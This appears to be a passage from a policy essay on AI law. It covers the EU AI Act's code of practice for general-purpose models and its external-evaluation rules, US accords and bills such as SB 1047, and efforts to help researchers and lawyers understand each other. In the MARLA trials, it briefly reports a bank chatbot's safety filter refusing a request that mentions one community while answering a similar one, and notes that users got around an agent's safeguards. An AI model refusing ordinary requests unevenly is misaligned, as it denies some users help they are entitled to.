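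In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust specialists whether a coordinated slowdown for safety needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many thought agency guidance or a prompt business review letter would be useful. One cited the engineers' case and doubted that agencies could weigh safety against lost competition. Another preferred regulation in advance, which would avoid the antitrust problem because companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal. This would require a legislature willing to pass such a law.

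By early December 2026, neither agency appears to have issued antitrust guidance on AI safety or published a letter about it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Congress delegated no power to make it, and no agency proposed it for public comment.

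A president's signature also cannot exempt companies from antitrust law. In 1940, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and rejected their defence that federal officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it. The accord's promises carry much less antitrust risk, because a company can hire an auditor without cutting output or raising prices. If the signatories had also agreed to delay their next models, Trump's approval would have given them little protection in court.

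Prosecutors may still consider the accord. On 3 December, the Justice Department issued a memo on companies' use of AI, which cited the accord and stressed the need for rigorous internal controls. Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department insisted it would not be a "general regulator" of AI. The memo is guidance and creates no new duty, but a company under investigation for a crime under existing law might have to explain why it lacked the controls it had promised.

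The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these matched what they told Congress and regulators. A safety researcher who helps write such a commitment should probably ask the company's lawyers whether it matches those statements. A promise like "we test every model before release" may be true of the main products but not of a small update, and the researcher is often the person who would know.

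## Drafting the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, like the White House Accord, but it sets out a way to comply with a binding law, the AI Act. Computer scientists had more direct control over its wording than over that of the American bills, because several of them led the groups that wrote it.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act is an EU regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. Article 53 requires companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to document the model, give other businesses the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

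Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their hardware secure.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047, and the Act does not consider the cost of training. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations for $60 million would have fallen outside the California bill, but Article 55 presumptively applies to it. The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The threshold therefore mostly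 determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the case, whereas SB 1047's thresholds determined whether the bill covered a newly trained model.

The AI Act's requirement to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" doesn't specify which tests to run or who should run them. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Act is a product safety law and relies heavily on harmonised standards for this kind of detail. These standards take a long time to write, so Article 56 provides for codes of practice that companies can use in the meantime.

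| Document | Who writes it | Effect on a model provider |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Parliament and the member states' governments | Binding |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies | Voluntary, but following it creates a presumption of compliance with the duties it covers |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, with help from the Commission's AI Office | Voluntary, and a recognised way to show compliance |
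| Commission guidelines | European Commission | Show how the Commission will apply the Act, though courts can disagree |

The European Commission's guidelines contain important details that are missing from the Act and the code. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the Commission promised guidance on when a company that fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's duties, a question the drafters of SB 1047 had also struggled with. The guidelines, which appeared in July 2025, suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, a company that used more than 10^25 to fine-tune it would become a provider.

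### What a signature changes

The code is not binding law, although its early wording suggested otherwise. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) called its main sections "rules for providers". A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) called them "commitments by providers", which is more accurate, because a company takes them on by signing. If a signatory skips a test it promised to run, the Commission can fine it only if it shows that the company broke the Act, though the skipped test could be useful evidence.

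A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. It can show compliance "through other appropriate methods", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic committed to sign in July 2025 and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a page by a participant in the drafting. Meta has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as the others, but it must justify its own way of meeting them. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

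Signing the code does not prove that a company complies with the AI Act. The final safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory could run every evaluation in the code and still break Article 55 by ignoring a serious danger that the drafters had not foreseen. The main benefit of signing is predictability, since the AI Office judges signatories against a text they have already read. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine.

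The final chapter calls for "purposive interpretation", which means reading each measure in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A strictly literal reader could easily misread the measures, as some of the computer scientists misread the bankruptcy statute. For example, signatories must run quick evaluations at suitable points during development, and may define those points by the computing power used. A company that restarted its count halfway through training, so that it never reached the next point, might be able to defend this under the wording of its own safety plan, but not under the purpose of the measure.

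### Who wrote the code

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group handled transparency and copyright, and another risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaigners, joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

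The chairs published three drafts, on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) dates the final text to 10 July 2025. That was about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and just over three weeks before the providers' duties began to apply.

The chairs had little time to deal with comments. Participants had two weeks to respond to the first draft and sent 354 written submissions. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports that they could also speak at working group meetings, where the chairs asked them questions through live polls. The chairs published the second draft three weeks after written comments closed and warned that they might not yet have considered the passages they had left unchanged. A participant whose objection had no effect therefore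 couldn't tell whether the chairs had rejected it or had not yet considered it. Unlike an American agency making a rule, the chairs did not have to answer significant objections, but they added boxes to the second draft that explained many of their changes.

Two law professors, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, led the part of the code on copyright, and two computer scientists, Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, led the part on transparency. Nine people led the work on safety, none of them a law professor. Bengio, Anka Reuel and Nitarshan Rajkumar came from computer science, Matthias Samwald studied AI in medicine, Schaake had been a legislator, and the other four had mostly worked on AI policy or system design. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* site, the nine described themselves as "independent AI experts with experience in industry, academia,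 and policymaking".

The drafters had legal help. The second draft credits the AI Office with "organisational support and legal advice", but it doesn't describe the advice, so it is hard to tell which passages the lawyers influenced. The later texts are more closely tied to the Act. In the first draft, the chairs left most references to the Act's articles for later. In the second, they began many commitments by naming the duty each would help fulfil, and in the final chapter they listed the relevant articles under each commitment. The nine also wrote in their statement that the safety chapter specifies "a way of complying" with some of the Act's obligations, a careful wording because there are other ways to comply.

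The chairs found at least one difficult legal problem in the Act. Article 55 requires providers of *models* to report serious incidents, but the Act defines a serious incident as one involving an AI *system*, meaning a product such as a chatbot that contains a model. In the first draft, the chairs asked participants whether the code should use the Act's definition or a different one.

Under the second draft, signatories would use the Act's definition but concentrate on incidents that were "more feasible to identify", such as deaths, disrupted infrastructure, and damage to property or the environment. The examples omitted the definition's remaining category, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. This was sensible advice for an engineer with limited time, because a death is easier to notice than unlawful discrimination. But a code cannot remove a category from a statutory definition,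 so a signatory that followed the advice and missed a serious rights violation could still have broken the Act.

### How external evaluation became a commitment

AI safety researchers have long wanted outsiders to test powerful models, because a company has reasons to stop looking once its own tests give reassuring results. Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluation but does not specify who should do it. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions "internal or independent external testing" where appropriate, but a recital can only help a court interpret a duty, not create one. The working group on governance therefore had to turn a technical recommendation into a commitment that the Act does not explicitly require.

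| Text | What the provider does before release | How it can avoid external testing |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Evaluates the model, with no mention of outsiders | – |
| First draft | Ensures "sufficient independent expert testing" | By arguing that outside testing is not "appropriate" |
| Second draft | Has outsiders assess certain risks | By showing that the model adds no risk and that it has the expertise to assess the model itself, or by failing to find a qualified assessor |
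| Third draft | Obtains an external risk assessment | By showing that the model is "sufficiently safe" |
| Final text | Has outsiders evaluate the model | By showing that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator |

The commitment in the first draft was to "sufficient" independent testing of powerful models, wording that could have come from a research paper. Most researchers would agree with it, but a company could easily have claimed that an afternoon of testing by a friendly consultant was sufficient. The chairs knew the text was unfinished and asked participants what made an evaluator suitable, when outside testing might be unnecessary, and how the code should deal with the shortage of experienced evaluators.

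They answered most of these questions in the second draft. A suitable assessor needed expertise in the particular risk, experience evaluating models where relevant, good information security and enough independence from the company. The company had to provide adequate time and access, and let the assessor report results without fear of retaliation. It could reject the assessor's conclusions but had to record the disagreement in its report to the AI Office. These answers made the commitment much easier to check. A regulator cannot easily measure whether testing was "meaningful", but can ask to see the contract, the assessor's qualifications and the record of any disagreement.

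The new conditions also had problems. A company could avoid outside assessment by showing that its model was similar to one already on the EU market. The draft counted two models as similar if "the majority of AI safety researchers" would expect them to have very similar risk profiles. There is no register of AI safety researchers, and the draft did not explain how to find out what most of them thought, although a company in doubt could ask the AI Office. An early version of SB 1047 had similarly relied on expert consensus.

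The logic also had a gap, because a company could end up assessing a risk alone after admitting that it lacked the expertise to do so. That lack of expertise was one reason for bringing in an outside assessor, but if the company searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its internal assessment. It had to explain in its report why there was no outside assessment, which would at least have alerted the AI Office.

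In March 2025, the Berlin think tank interface (2025) described mandatory assessment before release as "fiercely contested" and argued for it. By then, the chairs had moved towards that position. Under the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), a company would obtain an external assessment unless its model could "be deemed sufficiently safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, disliked much of the draft but welcomed this change because companies would find it harder to exempt themselves.

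The final requirement is in an appendix to the safety chapter. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, outsiders must evaluate the model unless it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or the company cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. Samwald and colleagues make clear that quick evaluations during development do not have to follow the appendix. Outsiders therefore need not check every intermediate version.

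Suppose a company's last model completed 30% of the tasks in a test of hacking ability and its new one completes 65%. Under the first draft, the company could have disputed whether outside testing was appropriate. Under the final text, it would struggle to claim that the two models pose a similarly low risk of cyberattacks, so it would have to hire an outside evaluator if it could find a qualified one. But qualified evaluators may be scarcest for the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, because few people have both the expertise and the necessary security arrangements. The exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator may therefore apply most often where outside evaluation would be most valuable.

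The requirement also became narrower. The first draft suggested that independent experts might examine a company's model, safety measures, risk management plan and final report. The final appendix concerns evaluations of the model. An outsider could find that a model gives useful instructions for an attack without having to judge the company's plan for preventing it. The code gained a fairly clear duty with limited exceptions but lost some of the broader scrutiny that the first draft had encouraged.

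### The performance indicators

The Act suggests that codes of practice include key performance indicators "as appropriate". In the second draft, the chairs proposed examples with numerical targets. For the highest level of risk, 80% of the evaluations in a company's report should be state of the art, and half of them should have been reproduced. The target for engineering time spent on eliciting a model's full capabilities was 75% of the hours the company spent on its largest project unrelated to safety. After a model's release, outside assessors should get access to it within 30 days of a formal request.

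The indicators were an attempt to turn standards into rules. Antón, the software engineer who objected to "promptly" in American health privacy law, might have preferred the 30-day limit. The percentages worked less well because a company could improve its score without improving its safety work.

For example, a company with ten evaluations, seven of them state of the art, would score 70% and miss the 80% target. If it left two of the weaker ones out of its report, it would score seven out of eight, or 87.5%, and meet the target while giving the AI Office less information. The target for engineering time had a similar flaw. If the company's largest other project took 40,000 hours, the target would be 30,000, but splitting that project into two equal parts would reduce the target to 15,000.

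The percentages were also less exact than they looked. The chairs defined a state-of-the-art method as one that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best, so a company calculating 80% might not be sure what to count. The chairs' own drafting principles warned against "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics".

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had no indicators, and the chairs told readers not to expect any in the final code. They had strengthened the reporting commitments instead. In the same draft, Peukert and Castets-Renard explain that they moved a few of the earlier indicators into the copyright measures. For example, a company would have to describe its copyright policy in a single document and make it easy to find out where to send a complaint, both of which are easy to check.

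The final safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues still has numbers, but many are time limits. A company must give the AI Office its safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and review the framework at least once a year. The chairs mostly went back to words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art" to describe the required quality of evaluations and safeguards. This division seems sensible, since judging the quality of an evaluation usually requires an expert, unlike checking a deadline.

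### Whether the drafts went beyond the Act

Companies objected that some commitments, including external evaluation, went further than the Act. Their argument was fair, since Article 55 does not mention outsiders and the word "or" in recital 114 can mean that a company may choose internal testing. In the second draft, the chairs replied that requiring outside assessment only in certain cases matched their interpretation of the recital. Their reading is also defensible, because a company that lacks the expertise to assess a risk may be unable to meet its duty under Article 55 without help.

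The objection matters less because the code is voluntary. A company that thought external evaluation went beyond the Act could refuse to sign, as Meta did after making a broader version of this complaint. But refusing has a disadvantage, because the code gives the Commission an obvious standard for judging other methods of compliance, so companies had good reason to care about its wording whether or not they signed.

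They also feared that external assessment would become a requirement for government approval of each model. The chairs answered that a company could disagree with its assessors and that its report was not due until release. This was true of the second draft, but under the first, companies would have sent their safety reports to the AI Office before deciding to release a model. They would also have had to say when a decision needed "authorisation from external actors", possibly including the AI Office. The first draft did not create a general power of approval, but the fear was reasonable, and the chairs changed the timing of the reports.

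Another dispute was over outside researchers' access to models after release. The first draft was vague on this, and few people objected. In the second, the chairs added "secure and non-restrictive access" and a promise by companies not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules. The American researchers who failed to get a copyright exemption had needed a similar promise. Once the commitment was specific, companies complained that it went beyond normal practice and could expose confidential information. The third draft summarised it more loosely as "facilitating exploratory independent external assessments" and left the details to a separate measure.

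Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, wrote in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that big companies could mostly comply with even the draft's most demanding requirements, though he had other concerns. He was judging whether companies could meet the requirements, not whether the Act called for them.

Civil society groups thought the drafts were becoming too weak. The Ada Lovelace Institute said that the third draft covered fewer risks than the first and seemed to protect whistleblowers less. The final text supports the complaint about risks. Under the first draft, signatories would have had to treat six kinds of risk as systemic, including large-scale illegal discrimination. The final text lists only four kinds that every signatory must assess, and discrimination is not among them. A company may still have to assess it if its own analysis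 finds that the risk is systemic.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that took part in the drafting, wrote in its comments that the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". It objected that providers had to disclose only contact details. That was roughly true of what the documentation measure made public, but the measure also required providers to give information to businesses that used their models and, on request, to the AI Office, as the corresponding parts of Article 53 require. The group wanted the code to require more openness than those parts of the Act. It could reasonably argue for that as policy, but such a change would have strengthened the companies' objection that the code went beyond the Act.

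Campaigners also complained that companies had better access to the chairs. Model providers had their own workshops in every drafting round, on top of the meetings open to all participants. The European Commission justified this by calling providers the "main addressees" of the code. Article 56 provides some basis for the arrangement, since it lets the AI Office invite providers to participate in the drafting, while civil society and academics may "support the process". The chairs shared minutes of the workshops and planned extra ones in the last round for civil society and for businesses that build on other companies' models, but most of the structure was already in place by then.

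### Enforcement and the MARLA paper

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves took effect. It can request information, examine a model, and order a company to restrict or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

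Enforcement requires lawyers and engineers to understand each other's work. Suppose the AI Office asks a company why it released a model without external evaluation, and the company cites benchmark results to argue that the model is similarly safe to an older one. A lawyer can identify the exemption and ask for the evidence, but may need an engineer to judge whether the benchmarks measure the relevant danger. The engineer, in turn, may not realise that the older model must itself comply with the code.

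*MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026) describes this problem across the whole AI Act. The group behind it includes technical and legal researchers from Luxembourg and Italy and a member of the AI Office. They write that an engineer who has to "assess robustness" will choose a benchmark and a numerical threshold, while a lawyer will think about the legal obligation and the state of the art. Neither can easily tell whether the other's answer is good enough.

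The paper's title stands for map, assess, report, learn and adapt. In the mapping stage, engineers and lawyers translate a legal duty into tests or procedures. They then run the tests and report the results in a form that others can compare. Companies and regulators use what they learn to improve their own practices, official guidance or eventually the law. The paper recommends recording lessons during mapping too, because that is when people are likely to discover that a legal requirement has no good test.

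They tried this on a chatbot at a Luxembourg bank. The first list of groups to check for bias had seven categories, such as country of origin. With the help of customer service staff, the team expanded it to 11 and wrote more than 100 test cases in three languages. The tests found no overt discrimination, but the chatbot's safety filter sometimes refused a request that mentioned one community and answered a very similar one that mentioned another. The testers had not designed their method to find this, and the bank decided to adjust the chatbot.

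In the other trial, an Italian start-up wanted to test an AI agent that helps companies assess the privacy risks of handling personal data. Legal experts played the role of the national regulator, and technical experts ran the tests. No data protection specialist was available for the testing, so the technical team had to learn the subject and decide for itself what counted as a correct answer. The tests still showed that users could get around the agent's safeguards, but the lack of a specialist made the other results harder to interpret.

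Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that these trials had no comparison group and so do not show that their method led to better results. The trials also involved finished AI products instead of general-purpose models, so they did not test Article 55 or the code. The method is deliberately general and does not specify which test satisfies which duty. A lawyer and an engineer using it would know to settle any disagreement about whether two models are "similarly safe" before testing, but they would have to work out the answer themselves.

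## Attempts to close the gap between researchers and lawyers

The MARLA trials had no comparison group, and neither do most other attempts to help researchers and lawyers understand each other. Their organizers usually know how many people took part, and sometimes what jobs those people took afterwards, but rarely whether anyone now reads a law more accurately.

### Reading a whole bill in public

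The simplest remedy is to read the whole bill and publish the reading, so that people argue about the text instead of someone's summary. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who says he is not a legal expert, did this for SB 1047 in February 2024, in May, and again in August after the last major amendments.

The August version of Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* quotes provisions, restates them in ordinary English, and then shortens the restatements, sometimes more than once. For example, it reduces a long block of quoted text on the duties that applied before training to an instruction to write down reasonable safety procedures and follow them. Mowshowitz warns that the shortest versions lose information, but a reader who doubts one can scroll up and check it, which few open letters make so easy.

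The method turned up real problems. In February, Mowshowitz asked in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* how a developer could know a model's benchmark scores before training it. This was close to the "catch-22" that the privacy committee removed four months later. But he missed the gap in how the bill treated modified models, and told readers that anyone with a derivative model was "fine by default". Several people pointed out this gap, and one argued that it might be unsafe to publish even an untrained model, because anything built from it would count as a derivative.

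In May, he conceded the point in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* and proposed a fix, along with other changes. Three of them resemble amendments in the 5 June version of the bill.

| Problem he raised in May | Text of 5 June |
|---|---|
| A modified model stayed the first developer's responsibility, however much training somebody else added | Responsibility moved once the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original computing power |
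| The bill asked whether a harm would be harder to cause without any covered model, so a model might count as hazardous just for being as useful as its competitors | The comparison allowed for covered models that had qualified for an exemption |
| Inflation would slowly lower the $500 million damage threshold | The threshold rose with inflation from 2026 |

Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called the 25% rule "essentially how I suggested this clause be fixed". The drafters may not have got the idea from him, since Dan Hendrycks, whose group co-sponsored the bill, had suggested something similar. One of the readers who had found the problems also disliked the repairs. He thought that patching each case as someone noticed it was bad design, and preferred a general duty not to make dangerous capabilities much easier to acquire. This was the old legal choice between a rule and a standard,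 which he had reached through a software engineer's dislike of special cases.

Mowshowitz also noticed the importance of the word "and" between the computing and cost thresholds in the June text, which meant both had to be met. He predicted that as prices fell, the cost threshold would become the real limit, perhaps within the year.

His guides also contain mistakes, which are instructive because he was trying so hard to be accurate. In May, he discussed the exemption as if it required only "reasonable assurance", and Astral Codex Ten made the same mistake by relying on his work. In June he wrote that his interpretation definitely applied now, whether or not it had been right before.

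In May he also argued that prosecutors rarely bring perjury cases, citing nine convictions in California in 2022 for perjury and some related offences. Those figures appear to come from the federal courts, but state prosecutors would have handled a false certificate under SB 1047. His conclusion may still be right, since Brookings also found that perjury cases are rare.

Mowshowitz's August guide includes words that had been deleted from the bill. The marked-up text showed deletions with a line through them, and the line disappeared when he pasted the text into his post, which could happen to anyone who copies a bill from a website. He warned readers that he might have missed some deletions, and he had. His quotation of the shutdown clause says "any all of the following", so a reader with only the guide could not tell whether "any" or "all" would be law.

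A few of the guide's errors are about law in general. It dismisses the bill's opening sections as declarations that "don't matter", although a court can use a legislature's findings to work out a law's purpose. It also quotes a dictionary that calls reasonable care "a subjective test", but courts apply an objective one. In an English case from 1837, a man whose haystack caught fire and burned his neighbour's cottages argued that he had used his own best judgment. The court held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence. An AI developer who sincerely believed in a poor safety plan would be held to the same kind of standard.

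The guide also says that the original developer remained responsible for cheap fine-tuning. Mowshowitz was describing what the drafters meant, and missed a drafting error that gave the final definition of a derivative a different meaning.

Shortening a guide adds a further risk of error. Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, the shorter magazine version of his guide, says that a developer could "apply for" the limited duty exemption, which sounds like asking an official for permission. The bill's official digest, in the copy on Legiplex, says that the developer would "determine" whether its model qualified. The mistake matters because many critics feared a licensing system.

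Mowshowitz's reading of another bill shows what a non-lawyer is likely to skip. In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published a model federal bill that would have required permits for the most advanced AI systems. In *RTFB* (roughly, "read the bill"), Mowshowitz skipped what he took to be boilerplate and admitted that he didn't know enough about legislation to recognise what was standard. He at first relied on Google's Gemini for the sections on how the new agency would make rules, which gave the agency much of its power.

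Mowshowitz also skipped the severability clause, which normally tells courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down part of it. A critic, Matt Mittelsteadt, had read it and found that it unusually said courts "should amend" an unconstitutional provision to preserve as much of its effect as the Constitution allowed. Mowshowitz then read the clause and decided that every law should have one. But the US Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to rewrite statutes to save them, because that is the legislature's job, so a lawyer would probably have questioned the word "amend".

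All this takes a lot of time. Mowshowitz spent "a lot of hours" on SB 1047, and every set of amendments made the previous guide less reliable. Few people want to do this work. When he asked on Twitter for others to read the CAIP bill, one person did. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, a commenter on *RTFB* complained that the bill neglected other countries, but said they had not read it yet.

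There is some evidence that the guides changed minds, but it comes from one reader. Astral Codex Ten says that its author was sceptical of SB 1047 until he saw Mowshowitz's analysis, and then thought it "a pretty good bill". His support doesn't show that he understood the bill better, because Mowshowitz was arguing for it in the same posts and may only have persuaded him.

Quoting a bill's text can quickly settle a question about it. In the comments on *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, one person worried that "hazardous" might cover anything in a public library, including how to build a bomb. A reply quoted the bill's definition, which counted only harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a model covered by the bill.

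The guides did not end the confusion. Someone told Mowshowitz about an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident that the state could not lower the $100 million threshold, although the final text settles the point. Brookings was still correcting misreadings on 27 September, two days before the veto. Nobody seems to have tested people's knowledge of the bill before and after they read a guide, though such a test would have been inexpensive.

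### Learning law by drafting it

The main argument for having researchers draft laws is that a drafter has to write every clause, including those a reader could skip. Drafting therefore makes researchers specify details that proposals such as "the government should monitor computing power" leave out, including who would do the monitoring and with what authority.

Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, complains that AI governance has at least three researchers for every advocate, and that many good proposals have no text a legislator could use. He wants researchers to draft bills themselves, or at least to write papers detailed enough for someone else to draft the bills. For example, he would replace "owners of advanced chips could register their location" with a proposal for the Department of Energy to hire three full-time staff to analyse annual reports on particular chips. A useful bill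 may be only three pages long. Textbooks on legislative drafting cost about $50, and in Congress the Office of Legislative Counsel corrects the formatting.

His best example is CAIP's own bill. Congressional staff kept asking which department would run the proposed office, so the group studied how the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security were organised. It also talked to people at NIST, the standards agency that many AI researchers would have thought of first. NIST does not regulate, and it did not want to house an office that would enforce AI safety rules. CAIP concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office. Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same arrangement in December 2024.

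Green-Lowe thinks a literature review would not have revealed this, because academics seldom write about what NIST wants. He is probably right about NIST's preferences, though anyone could have looked up its legal powers. The more useful lesson is that writing the draft raised the question, because a bill has to specify who will do the oversight, while a paper can recommend "government oversight" without naming an agency.

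Congress could also give NIST regulatory powers that it now lacks. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill that members of Congress proposed in 2026, would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into statute. The center is inside NIST, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. Under the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the center would license the organisations that audit AI developers, which is a regulator's job.

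Drafting also makes people justify their numbers. Stuart Russell has suggested banning autonomous weapons that weigh less than 400 grams, to prevent swarms that target people but allow weapons that destroy tanks. Green-Lowe suspects the figure comes from an 1868 declaration on exploding bullets. A treaty with that limit would ban a 300-gram anti-tank weapon and allow a 500-gram antipersonnel weapon, if designers can build them.

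Publishing a draft bill lets critics find specific mistakes that they could not find in a white paper recommending "appropriate penalties". Mowshowitz noticed that CAIP's bill asked developers to register a system's final benchmark scores before they had trained it, a problem he had already seen in SB 1047. He also noticed that the bill made it a misdemeanour to use an advanced model without a permit but a felony to train one after being refused a permit, which would have given developers who expected a refusal a reason not to apply.

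Other critics objected to the whole approach. A writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill "abjectly unconstitutional". A critic on an effective altruism forum thought the bill read like an agency's regulation, because it put computing thresholds into a statute that Congress would find hard to update. CAIP's supporters replied that the agency could change the thresholds. Someone else worried that publishing such a strict bill with no supporters lined up would make AI safety advocates look naive. This last worry seems only partly serious to me, since a model bill is meant to start a discussion, but a group that opens with its maximum demand does lose some goodwill.

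It is also unclear how much drafting teaches a researcher, because CAIP's chief drafter, Green-Lowe, was already a lawyer. He graduated from Harvard Law School in 2010 and worked on product safety cases before he joined. The four volunteers who started the group had no political experience, and most of them left soon after it hired professionals. Green-Lowe then recruited policy specialists and people from AI safety and had them teach each other. The NIST episode shows that drafting can fill a gap in a lawyer's knowledge of government, but it doesn't show whether a computer scientist with a $50 textbook would learn as much.

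The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) averaged about six full-time staff over less than two years. Its *Model Legislation* page offered the bill with a two-page summary, a section-by-section explanation, a cost estimate and a policy brief. In April 2025, CAIP released a revised bill that relied more on private auditors to appeal to Republicans (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Soon afterwards, Green-Lowe announced that the group would have to close within 30 days unless it found more money.

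By then the group had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and three of the offices had accepted its edits to their bills. One kind of edit made sure that a new power went to an agency able to use it, which the group had learned to check from the NIST episode. None of the three bills passed, which Green-Lowe blames on an unusually unproductive Congress. He would not name the offices because that would break Washington's conventions, so outsiders cannot compare the texts. The accepted edits are better evidence of skill than the meetings, which show access, but the account of those edits comes from a fundraising appeal.

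### Specialist institutes and company lawyers

Researchers who do not want to learn legal drafting can ask someone who knows how to do it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is a think tank of lawyers that advises governments, companies and campaigners. It began at Harvard Law School in 2019 as the Legal Priorities Project, which studied several kinds of risk before settling on AI. It now has one team working on American law, one on the EU's AI Act and code of practice, and one on longer-term research.

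LawAI says it turns "vague wish lists into concrete text". Like CAIP's drafting, this addresses the problem of vague proposals, but researchers rely on lawyers for the legal knowledge. A researcher can explain what a dangerous capability is, and a lawyer can check whether an opponent could exploit the wording of the definition. This works only if the researcher consults the lawyer before publishing.

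Some of the advice is public. In *Congress Should Do Something* (July 2026), Bullock called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but harmful overall as written because it would override so many state AI laws. A machine learning researcher who judged the bill by its audits and safety reports could easily have supported it without considering its effect on other laws. Bullock's conclusion that the bill would do more harm than good is a policy view, and another lawyer could accept his reading of the bill and still want it to pass.

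The institute's fellowships mostly train lawyers to work on AI. For a ten-week programme in summer 2027, LawAI offers $1,800 a week in the United States, along with a mentor and a week in Washington. It expects most successful applicants to have a strong legal background and a deep understanding of American, EU or British law. It will consider "exceptional candidates" from computer science and some other fields, but they must explain how their research could shape law or policy. Anyone who wants to do technical research has to find their own technical supervisor.

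This is a reasonable policy for a small legal institute, but it does little for the machine learning researcher who wants to understand a statute. It focuses on lawyers instead, and a lawyer with good technical knowledge may prevent the same mistakes. Former fellows have gone on to the US Commerce Department, the EU's AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and AI companies. These jobs show that employers valued the fellows, but they don't show what the fellowship taught them. LawAI also says that its work has "significantly shaped" how the EU implements its rules, but it gives no example that an outsider could check.

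Researchers at AI companies can also consult the company's own lawyers. This is quick and free for the researcher, and it might prevent a false claim about a bill from appearing under the company's name. But an in-house lawyer's client is the company. If an employee wants to support a bill that the company opposes, the lawyer may explain the text well but still advise against publishing anything because of the risk to the company. An employee considering reporting a safety problem needs their own lawyer.

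### Technologists in legislatures and agencies

Government fellowships place technical people with the staff who work on bills. Staff can ask the fellows what fine-tuning costs instead of searching Twitter for leaked figures, as the California privacy committee's staff seem to have done for training data. The fellows learn things that statutes don't mention, such as which committee controls a bill and how late someone can still change it.

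TechCongress, a non-profit, has placed more than 100 technologists with members of Congress and committees since 2016, usually for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began in 2022, trains specialists in AI and other emerging technologies and helps them find posts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a larger scheme for scientists since 1973. These fellowships usually pay the fellow, so an office gets expert help at little cost. The fellow gives up a year of research and often a much larger salary.

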